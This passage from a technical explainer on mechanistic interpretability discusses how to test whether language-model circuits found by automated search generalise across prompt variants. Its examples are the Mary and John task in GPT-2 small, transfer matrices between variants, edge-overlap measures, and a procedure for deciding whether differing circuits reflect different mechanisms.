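The formula follows from how the runs delete prompts. Each run deletes a given prompt with probability p, and replacing that prompt can affect only the runs that keep it. With r replacements, at least a share pʳ of the runs deletes all the replaced prompts, so the inclusion rate can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the rate started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows one replacement, because 0.6 is above 0.55 but 0.36 is not. With p = 0.99 it allows 59, but each run then keeps only about 1% of the prompts, so the dataset must be large.

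Anani and colleagues state that a certified decision stays the same after up to r changes. The formula guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same, which is slightly weaker. Suppose a search includes a component unless the data contain one particular prompt. On a dataset without that prompt, the component's inclusion rate is 100%. Adding the prompt lowers the rate to p, which is 60% in the example above. Most runs still include the component, but the rate is now below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain.

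In GPT-2 small, they applied the method to EAP-IG. On the Mary and John task, both the certified and the ordinary circuit reached 100% accuracy, but the certified one used 58% fewer connections. The reductions were 38% on a harder version of the task and 75% on the year-range task. They chose p and τ separately for each language task and report the best setting, so a new user may get smaller reductions. Because they reuse computations between runs, 1,000 searches take about 2.4 times as much computation as one.

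The guarantee covers small edits to one dataset, with one search algorithm. Changing five of 500 prompts affects 1% of the set, whereas a new template replaces every prompt. A stable component can also be incorrect. If every prompt shares an irrelevant feature, every run of the search can select the components that respond to that feature, and the method will certify them.

A component can be important even if the method abstains on it. If two heads can each do the same job and the search picks one or the other depending on the sample, both may have inclusion rates near 50%. The method would then leave out both, although the model needs at least one of them.

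## Testing the finding on other kinds of prompt

Researchers found the published Mary and John circuit using sentences built from 15 templates. GPT-2 small can also complete sentences that follow other patterns, and the circuit may not explain how. To find out, a researcher repeats the measurement on prompt variants, which keep the task but change the wording, syntax, complexity or domain.

### Held-out prompts and new kinds of prompt

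Researchers usually test a circuit on held-out prompts, which they didn't use to find it. If the same generator produced both sets, the held-out prompts only recombine the same names and objects in the same sentence patterns. A good score then shows that the search did more than fit its own sample, but it is little evidence that the circuit works on sentence patterns the generator never produces.

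Some tests fall between these two cases. A researcher can reserve some names for the test, or search on 12 of the 15 templates and test on the other three. The second option supports a claim about "templates like these", but only weakly, because the test covers just three templates even if it uses a thousand sentences. Reporting a separate score for each template shows readers how few were tested.

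### Changing one thing at a time

If a variant changes several things at once, a failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks, each meant to differ from a basic version in one respect. Seven belong to the Mary and John task. One of these is the basic version, which mixes both orders of the names, and the table shows the other six in shortened form.

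| Variant | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver first | Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Giver first | John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Passive | Mary and John went to the store, and John was given a drink by | Mary |
| Three names | Mary, John and Sam went to the store, and John and Mary gave a drink to | Sam |
| Added sentence | Mary and John went to the store. Mary was on the phone. John gave a drink to | Mary |
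| Letters | Person X and Person Y went to the store, and Person X gave a drink to Person | Y |

Another 17 variants concern entity binding, where the model has to match items to boxes, as in "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the". These vary the number of items from two to eight, the position of the queried item in a list of eight, the punctuation, or the labels on the boxes. Five addition variants change the number of operands or the phrasing. The last three change the length of the pattern in a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of names.

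The position variants best isolate the factor they test, since the list stays the same and only the box in the question changes. Two of the Mary and John variants change more than the factor they are named for. In the passive sentence, the missing name is the giver's instead of the receiver's, so the meaning changes along with the syntax. The letter variant replaces names with letters, but it also repeats the word "Person" and puts it directly before the answer, so a circuit that fails on this variant may be failing because of the extra word.

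Other studies vary a single factor more finely. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for copying common and rare tokens, using four frequency bands and a control. They ran three independent searches for each, so they could compare differences between bands with differences between searches in the same band. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 sets, one for each combination of lengths of the two numbers, from one to eight digits. Sun ranked the model's connections by importance in each set and grouped sets with similar rankings. With a rank correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff for similarity, this gave about five families, such as problems with a longer first number. With a cutoff of 0.4, it gave only one.

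Some changes to a prompt can't be limited to one factor. Translating a prompt changes its word order, its tokens and how much the model was trained on the language. If the effect is weaker on a translated prompt, it is hard to tell why without other variants that change some of these factors separately, such as one that uses the new word order in the original language.

### Checks on each variant

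Before testing a circuit on a variant, a researcher has to check that the model can still do the task. In tests by Rai and colleagues, GPT-2 small answered 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly, but only 68.4% of those with an added sentence and 60.8% of those with three names. It got no addition problems right and at most 54.6% in any version of entity binding, so Rai and colleagues left it out of both tasks. If accuracy differs between variants, a circuit's low score on one of them may reflect harder prompts instead of a different mechanism. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly removes this difference but also changes the prompt distribution, so it is best to report results with and without this filter.

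The clean prompt and its donor also have to differ in the same information as before. For most of the Mary and John variants, Rai and colleagues replaced the second mention of the giver with a random name, which removes the repetition. With three names, they had to replace two at once. For entity binding, they changed the box in the question to one that isn't in the list, and for addition they used an unrelated problem. Patching therefore traces the repetition in the Mary and John variants, the queried box in entity binding, and everything about the numbers in addition, so comparisons within a task are easier to interpret than comparisons between tasks.

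The clean and corrupted prompts must also produce clearly different outputs. Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by activations from the corrupted prompts. A score of 0 therefore means full ablation and not, as in the earlier formula, no preference. For Qwen2.5-7B with coloured boxes, the two terms in the denominator were almost equal. The score became so unstable that resampling the test prompts could move it by about 122 percentage points, and Rai and colleagues dropped the comparison.

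Patching copies activations between matching positions, so the two prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens. Comparing circuits across formats is harder. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same five tasks as text and as images, for example counting objects in a list of words or in a picture. They divided each prompt into the data, the question and the final position, and matched these parts across formats. The circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, but the division into parts showed that the difference mattered mainly for the data. Using one format's components for the question or the final position in the other format's circuit had little effect on faithfulness, while exchanging the components for the data greatly reduced it.

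### Prompts that should defeat the published algorithm

Researchers can also test an explanation with variant prompts that change something it depends on. Wang and colleagues did this by repeating both names, but they tested only the full model on those prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and in a harder version they added a third sentence about Mary. The table shows average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind.

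| Times Mary occurs | Full model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model on prompts where the circuit's algorithm should give no answer or the wrong one. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original sentences only "John" occurs twice, so the published circuit connects the heads that detect repetition to the second "John" and to no other repeated name. The test ablates every connection outside the circuit, including those from the second "Mary". The heads can then detect only John's repetition, so the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from John, and the ablation itself determines which name the circuit rejects.

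S-Inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-Inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be how that model still usually gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues then restored connections from the repeated mentions of Mary. Adding 10 connections to the original 110 brought faithfulness to 0.77 when the name occurs twice, and adding 20 brought it to 0.79 when it occurs three times. The new circuits use all 26 original heads, and 92% and 85% of their connections, respectively, come from the original circuit. The overlap in connections is partly a result of the method, because they built the new circuits by adding to the original one. The reuse of heads has better support, because they also measured the effects of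 every head in the model and found no important new Name Movers or S-Inhibition heads.

The published heads therefore generalise further than the published algorithm does. A faithfulness score above 1 on a new variant should not count as a success, because a score of 2.586 means the circuit's behaviour is far from the model's.

### The transfer matrix

Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for a separate circuit on each variant, with 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from the others. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test prompts. The table shows part of the matrix for Qwen2.5-7B on entity binding, where the variants differ in the position of the queried item.

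| Circuit found on | Tested on item 1 | Item 3 | Item 5 | Item 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Item 3 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Item 5 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Item 8 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The diagonal shows how well each circuit does on its own variant. Comparing another entry with the diagonal entry in its row shows how much worse the circuit does on a different variant than on its own. Comparing it with the diagonal entry in its column shows how far the circuit falls short of the one made for the test prompts.

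The circuit for item 1 scores 0.27 on questions about item 8, which is 0.66 below the 0.93 scored by the circuit for item 8. Rai and colleagues describe this as a fall from 0.93 on item 1, but their full results give this circuit 0.80 on its own prompts, so its score falls by 0.53. The circuit clearly fails on item 8 by either comparison.

For other entries, the two comparisons disagree. The circuit for item 5 scores 0.77 on item 3, which is about the same as on its own prompts but 0.31 below the circuit for item 3, which scores 1.08. The circuit for item 5 is weaker overall, so its shortfall is little evidence that the model processes the two positions differently. A row that is low throughout, including on the diagonal, usually indicates a poor circuit. The evidence for a difference between variants is stronger when a circuit does well on its own prompts but badly on other prompts that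 have a good circuit of their own.

### When a transfer counts as a failure

Rai and colleagues used the comparison down the column and set a noise floor for each variant with the bootstrap:

1. Draw two new test sets from the variant's 200 test prompts, with replacement, and score the variant's own circuit on both.
2. Record the absolute difference between the scores, and repeat this 2,000 times.
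3. Take the 95th percentile of these differences as the variant's noise floor.
4. Count the transfer from variant i to variant j as a failure if the circuit from i falls short of j's own circuit by more than the larger of the two floors.

The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. The criterion is probably strict for test prompts alone, because it uses the difference between two separate samples. The two circuits being compared run on the same prompts, so some of the noise cancels.

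But the floor doesn't account for variation in the search. Circuits found using separate halves of one variant's prompts had an edge overlap of only 0.58, so some of the measured failures may come from an unlucky search. Repeating the search several times per variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would show how many do.

Under the criterion, a higher score also counts as better, even above 1. The circuit for item 8 counts as failing on item 3 because it scores 0.96, below the 1.08 scored by the circuit for item 3, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. Comparing each score's distance from 1 would avoid this, and would also detect overshoots like those of the published circuit on repeated names.

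### Results for 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues compared only variants from the same axis of change, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This gave 136 pairs. Each variant's circuit transferred to the other variant in 43 pairs, only one circuit transferred in 86, and neither did in 7.

| Task | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
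| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The pairs are also not independent. Each circuit appears in many of them, so a few weak circuits could produce many one-way results.

Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The example of items 3 and 5 adds another possibility, that one search found a better circuit. A failure can also be too small to matter. No circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, but two pairs still counted as one-way because the noise floors were so low.

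The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence of different mechanisms, because one weak circuit can't easily explain failures in both directions. The table lists each shortfall in percentage points.

| Model | Variants compared | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names, letters | 14.2 | 10.1 |
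| Qwen2.5-7B | Names, letters | 7.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three names, added sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Item 1, item 8 | 39.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Item 3, item 8 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Item 4, item 8 | 30.1 | 5.9 |

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Changing names to letters causes failures in both directions in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the added word "Person" could be responsible. The result for items 4 and 8 is fragile because one shortfall is 5.9 points, only slightly above the noise floor of 5.3. The failures between items 1 and 8 in Llama are large in both directions and come from the cleanest kind of variant.

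Edge overlap separated the outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Overlap alone could not distinguish the last two groups.

Successful transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a failure. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the tests that had found broad transfer between frequency bands detected this difference.

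### Name order

Researchers call the two name orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the receiver and B is the giver. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA. The gap that Miller and colleagues found in 2024 favours BABA.

Rai and colleagues' full results show the same tendency in GPT-2 small for circuits found by automatic search. Six of their seven Mary and John circuits scored higher on BABA than on ABBA. The exception was the circuit found on ABBA sentences alone, which scored 0.59 on ABBA and 0.52 on BABA. The circuit found on both orders together scored 0.40 on ABBA, 0.76 on BABA and 0.73 on the mixed prompts, so a reader who saw only the mixed score would miss the weak result on ABBA.

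The tendency doesn't hold in the larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B all seven circuits scored higher on ABBA, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two orders differed by at most 0.05. The gap therefore depends on the model, and researchers have to measure it separately in each one.

Name order also affects the model's own performance when both names are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and the extended circuit both had higher logit differences when the receiver came first. They suggest that head 2.2 contributes to this. This early head in the circuit carries information from one token to the next, and it attended much more to whichever name came first. The difference in performance doesn't conflict with the higher faithfulness on BABA sentences, because faithfulness compares the circuit with the model and doesn't measure how well the model performs.

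### Why pooling the prompts doesn't solve the problem

One response to these failures is to put all the variants into one dataset and search for a single circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks to see what such a circuit would contain. The table shows the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
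|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture is faithful to both. This circuit is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, not a new common mechanism. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

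This happens because the search averages each connection's score over all prompts. A connection that scores 1.0 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 0.5 in an even mixture, which can still be well above the cutoff. Connections that matter only for entity binding survive too. The average doesn't show whether a connection had a moderate effect on every prompt or a large effect on half of them. A mechanism that matters for only 5% of the prompts can disappear, because its connections would average 0.05.

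Across ten combinations of model and task pair, no circuit from an even mixture scored below 0.46 on either task. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. Measuring each connection's effect directly, which was feasible only in GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern. The proportions didn't have to be equal. When Mary and John prompts made up 30% of a mixture with repeated sequences, the circuit in GPT-2 small was already 88% as faithful on them as a circuit made for that task.

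The effect doesn't always appear. With EAP, a cruder gradient estimate than EAP-IG, the mixture of addition and entity binding gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. A pooled search can therefore cover both mechanisms or mostly miss one, and the average score may not show which happened. Pooling can still support the claim that a set of connections is enough for a stated mix of prompts, as long as the report includes a separate score for each kind of prompt.

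### Grouping prompts by attribution pattern

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before searching, without using labels for the task or variant. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the importance of every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance, and record only which connections are in the set.
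3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Search for a circuit in each group.

As a control, they divided the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. This matters because several circuits can cover a dataset better than one even if the groups are arbitrary.

In all three models, when the dataset contained different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method divided Mary and John prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups. The circuits from each task's groups were faithful on that task and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

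The results were weaker within a task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, all the Mary and John prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The circuits from these groups clearly covered different variants in four pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random division.

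Finding separate clusters of prompts doesn't prove that the model uses separate mechanisms for them. In Llama-3.1-8B, clustering by attribution patterns perfectly separated addition problems written in symbols from those written in words. But when each kind's circuit was tested on the other kind of problem, it scored no more than 0.03 below the circuit found for that problem.

The researcher also partly chooses the number of groups. For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues set it to the known number of variants, after their automatic rule had given a median of 10 groups for datasets with only two or three variants. Someone with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know that number. Any errors in the gradient estimates also carry over to the groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses, which a researcher can test by checking whether each circuit fails on new prompts from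 other groups.

### Consistency across examples of one kind

Other evidence suggests that a model uses much the same large components from one example to the next. The task circuits of Li and Subramani contain the components that rank in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. To see how well these circuits fit individual prompts, they measured

reuse = average share of each prompt's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit

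For attention heads and MLP layers, median reuse across five models and six tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so most components that mattered on one prompt also mattered on most others. Reuse depends on how many prompts a component must matter on to count as reused. With EAP-IG, average reuse was 60.8% when a component had to rank in the top 10% for at least 85% of the prompts, and 38.5% when it had to do so for all of them.

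For single neurons, median reuse was only about 4% with either method. The same MLP layer can therefore matter on nearly every prompt, while the neurons that matter within it change from prompt to prompt. Researchers who claim that a model processes all examples "in the same way" need to specify whether they mean layers and heads or neurons.

These results are compatible with the failures that Rai and colleagues found. Li and Subramani counted components and compared examples of one kind of prompt per task, while Rai and colleagues counted connections and compared different kinds of prompt. The same heads can have different connections on different prompts, as the extended circuits for repeated names show.

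High reuse is also weaker evidence for a shared task mechanism than it appears, because some components matter for almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. High reuse doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs the tasks well, either. In OLMo-2-1B, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

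## Deciding whether a different circuit is a different mechanism

Searches on two sets of prompts for the same task can return circuits that share few connections. The model may carry out a different computation on each set, but the circuits could also differ when the computation is the same. The model may have several interchangeable routes for that computation, and each search may have kept a different one. Connections with scores near the cutoff may have been kept in one search and dropped in the other. Or one set may use words that are rarer in the training data, which can change how strongly the model uses a connection without changing what the connection does.

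### What edge overlap measures

Edge overlap depends on how large the two circuits are. Even if a circuit of 100 connections lies entirely inside one of 400, the overlap is only 0.25. It helps to report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains, which here is 100%.

Two circuits can also overlap by chance. If their connections were chosen at random, circuits with a and b connections out of N possible would share about ab/N. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, so two random circuits of 1,000 would share about 31, a Jaccard overlap of 0.016. In Pythia-70M, where the searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues kept about 31% of all connections, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.18.

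The measure gives every connection the same weight, so exchanging ten connections that barely matter lowers it more than losing one essential connection. It also depends on how finely a study describes connections. Two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently, or connect them in the same way but send different information along the connections.

### Circuits that depend on the sentence pattern

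Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts, where the model has to follow a noun such as "keys" with a plural verb. They chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error fell below 0.2, then compared every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups that matched two groups of sentence patterns. Circuits from different prompts overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups, so noise in the search can't explain the split. The circuits also varied with the sentence pattern on the Mary and John task, and in Pythia-160M.

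A possible reason is the position of the noun that changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. In six of the 15 sentence patterns, it is the last word, as in "The keys". In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The keys from the cabinets", so attention heads have to carry the information that it is plural to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. If this is how the two groups divide, the model needs an extra step for one of them. But that step alone wouldn't easily explain an overlap near zero, because one would still expect both groups to share some connections for getting from a plural noun to a plural verb.

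Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits without patching. When a head attended from one token to another, they looked for the earlier components that caused this and the direction in which each one wrote. They kept a small set of these signals whose removal would bring the attention below a threshold, then repeated the process for the heads that sent them. This gave a circuit for a single prompt from one ordinary run of the model.

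They applied the method to Mary and John prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, and found that the kind of prompt change that mattered depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

These comparisons are finer than Wu's because they count a connection as shared only if it uses the same direction in both circuits. Name Mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters, but the signals it receives at the last token differ so much between them that their cosine similarity is negative. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals in words. When the giver comes first, four heads mark the receiver's name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a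 matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 then attends to the marked name. When the receiver comes first, the descriptions are vaguer, for example "structural or sequence-completing token".

The clusters are better evidence than the descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than it fitted random text. The detailed comparison also uses one representative circuit from each cluster.

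They found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, and comparing heads would have missed the grouping by language.

### Different circuits with the same effect

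Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were in a copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for repeated searches within one band, so the low overlap between bands is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. Across five models, overlap was 0.013 to 0.032 lower between bands than within them. This difference was statistically reliable in every model, so frequency does influence which connections the search keeps, but very little.

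Most of the connections that seemed specific to one band were borderline. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of three searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ranked all connections with EAP-IG, a method they had not used to find the circuits. For a circuit of 1,000 connections, their results would rank the median band-specific connection between about 1,100th and 3,300th, depending on the model, and the median connection found in every band between 390th and 500th.

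Other results suggest that a model can have interchangeable routes for the same computation. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections that the search found in all five conditions (the four bands and a mixed control) kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. If a computation has several routes and each search finds only some of them, keeping only the connections found by every search can remove parts of every route. The strict intersection of several circuits can therefore fail even when they all perform the same computation.

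In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-token circuits.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where copying worked best, which was in the last quarter of each network. By that layer the stream may already contain the answer, so copying it would work even if the two bands had reached the answer in different ways.

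Token frequency did affect when the model reached its answer. When the final readout is applied to each layer in turn, the prediction for rare tokens settles 78–90% of the way through the network, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The full model shows the same delay, so the circuit search didn't create it. Token frequency can therefore change how a computation proceeds through the layers even when circuits transfer well between frequency bands.

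Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) kept the prompts the same and looked for circuits that differed as much as possible. Their search uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, and sets the others to zero. After finding a circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Circuit A has 1,158 connections and circuit B has 1,289. They share 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits combined. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit on its own ranks the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt.

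Chen and colleagues also report a circuit with only three connections. When they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found good circuits. They conclude that several mechanisms support the task in the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation.

Their figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. When they removed circuit A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, close to guessing, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections. Either B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, or other connections interfere with it when the rest of the network is running. A search over so many possible combinations may also assemble a circuit that works in isolation but contributes little in the full model. The result is good evidence that perfect accuracy doesn't identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence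 that GPT-2 uses both circuits on ordinary prompts.

### Why paraphrasing seemed to change so little

A result from Méloux and colleagues seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for circuits from bootstrap resamples. Rewording the prompts appears to have changed the circuits less than resampling did.

The two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Five combinations of model and task appear in all three of their experiments:

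| How the prompts changed | Average overlap | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

The gap between bootstrap and paraphrases is even wider on matched tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain it. But the bootstrap circuits reproduce the model's answers much less well, so new datasets are the better baseline. Compared with new datasets, paraphrasing didn't lower the overlap on average, although in Llama-3.2-1B on year ranges the overlap fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

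This doesn't show that each wording uses the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing connections, while Wu and colleagues searched on each prompt separately. Suppose every dataset contains equal numbers of prompts from two templates, and each template uses a separate set of 100 connections. Searches on single prompts give an overlap of 0 between templates, but searches on whole datasets can return all 200 connections every time, which gives an overlap of 1. If the paraphrased datasets mix several wordings, averaging could hide circuits specific to one wording.

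The changes also differ in kind. A paraphrase of a Mary and John sentence still repeats one name, while Wu's verb-agreement patterns change where the important noun appears. Some circuits in the paraphrasing study are also tiny, such as the Mary and John circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had 3 to 12 connections depending on the search settings. Replacing one connection out of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75, so small differences between average overlaps mean little.

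| Study | What changed | Prompts per circuit | What counts as shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence pattern | 1 | Connection | Almost none between two groups |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | 1 | Connection and direction | Higher within name orders (GPT-2 small) or wordings (Pythia-160M) |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Token frequency | 1,050 | Connection | 0.37–0.76 between bands, 0.39–0.80 within |
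| Méloux and colleagues | Paraphrase | A dataset | Connection | 0.80 |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing, but the search avoids overlap | A dataset | Connection | 0.04 |

The results are compatible because a large change in sentence structure can alter which connections matter on a single prompt while the average over many prompts stays much the same. Searching for a circuit on each paraphrase separately, with all circuits the same size, would show how much variation between paraphrases the averaging hides.

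### A decision procedure

Bayat Makou and colleagues' control experiment gives an idea of what a real difference looks like. It used small transformers that followed one of two rules depending on a cue. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits from different searches for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, where chance would give 0.14. When they added the connections specific to one rule to the connections that all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other rule did not improve. In the frequency experiments, by contrast, connections specific to one band improved accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own.

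For two templates, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Compare the overlap with the noise floor from repeated searches within each template, using circuits of the same size. If the two are about equal, the difference in connections is no evidence of different mechanisms.
2. Swap the circuits. Run each circuit on the other template's prompts and compare it with that template's own circuit. If both swaps work, the differing connections are probably borderline or belong to interchangeable routes. Ranking them with a second method helps to separate these cases, because borderline connections should rank near the cutoff.
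3. Compare the circuits at a coarser level, such as heads or the roles that heads play. If the heads match and the connections don't, the templates may use the same parts in different ways.
4. Intervene on the intermediate variable that the explanation names, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Copy the activation said to carry it from one template to the other, at a layer before the answer appears, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

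Keeping whole components is a more lenient test than keeping only the selected connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections found in every frequency band, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62. It rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. A set of heads can therefore perform well because of connections that the search did not select.

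A failed swap is the strongest evidence of different mechanisms when the reverse swap also fails. The variable test then shows whether the templates still share an intermediate step.

### One pair of templates

For example, the answer in the Mary and John task is "Mary" whether the sentence starts with "Mary and John" (receiver first) or "John and Mary" (giver first).

In GPT-2 small, circuits differ more between name orders than within each order. Franco and colleagues' circuits for single prompts separate cleanly by name order, even though each order includes many wordings.

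Swapping circuits between sentence orders suggests a smaller difference. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on receiver-first sentences kept most of its faithfulness on giver-first ones. But it was much less faithful on those sentences than the circuit found on both orders, so it probably lacks something useful for them. These circuits came from a different search method than Franco's, and a proper test would use one method throughout.

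The two orders look more alike at the level of heads. Head 9.9 copies the name in both, and many of the signals between heads are the same. The clearest difference is in the input to head 9.9.

This difference could mean that there are two mechanisms, or one mechanism that uses a variable with two values. Suppose earlier heads compute whether the receiver's name comes first or second, and send this to head 9.9. The two orders would give opposite values of the same variable, which could explain the negative cosine similarity. Copying the signal from a giver-first sentence into a receiver-first one should make head 9.9 attend to the second name, changing the answer to "John". Copying it the other way should make the head attend to the first name, which is also "John". If the signal carried the name to avoid instead of its position, neither copy would change the answer. The patches by Makelov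 and colleagues favour a position variable, since changing the position signal in the residual stream flipped more than half of the answers.

GPT-2 small could still have a special route for one order, since Franco's descriptions suggest that it relies on the "second item" signal only when the giver comes first. A researcher could test this by removing that signal from the second name in both orders. If performance drops only on giver-first sentences, the two orders depend on different cues. If it drops in both orders, the signal probably also helps the model avoid the second name when that name is wrong, and a single mechanism could explain both orders. Without this test, the evidence supports the claim that head 9.9 receives different signals in the two orders, but not that GPT-2 small has two mechanisms for the task.

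### Whether a task can have one complete circuit

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because different templates use different circuits and nobody can test the unlimited number of templates that could express a task. If so, changing a known circuit can't reliably control the model's behaviour on untested templates. In one example, they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

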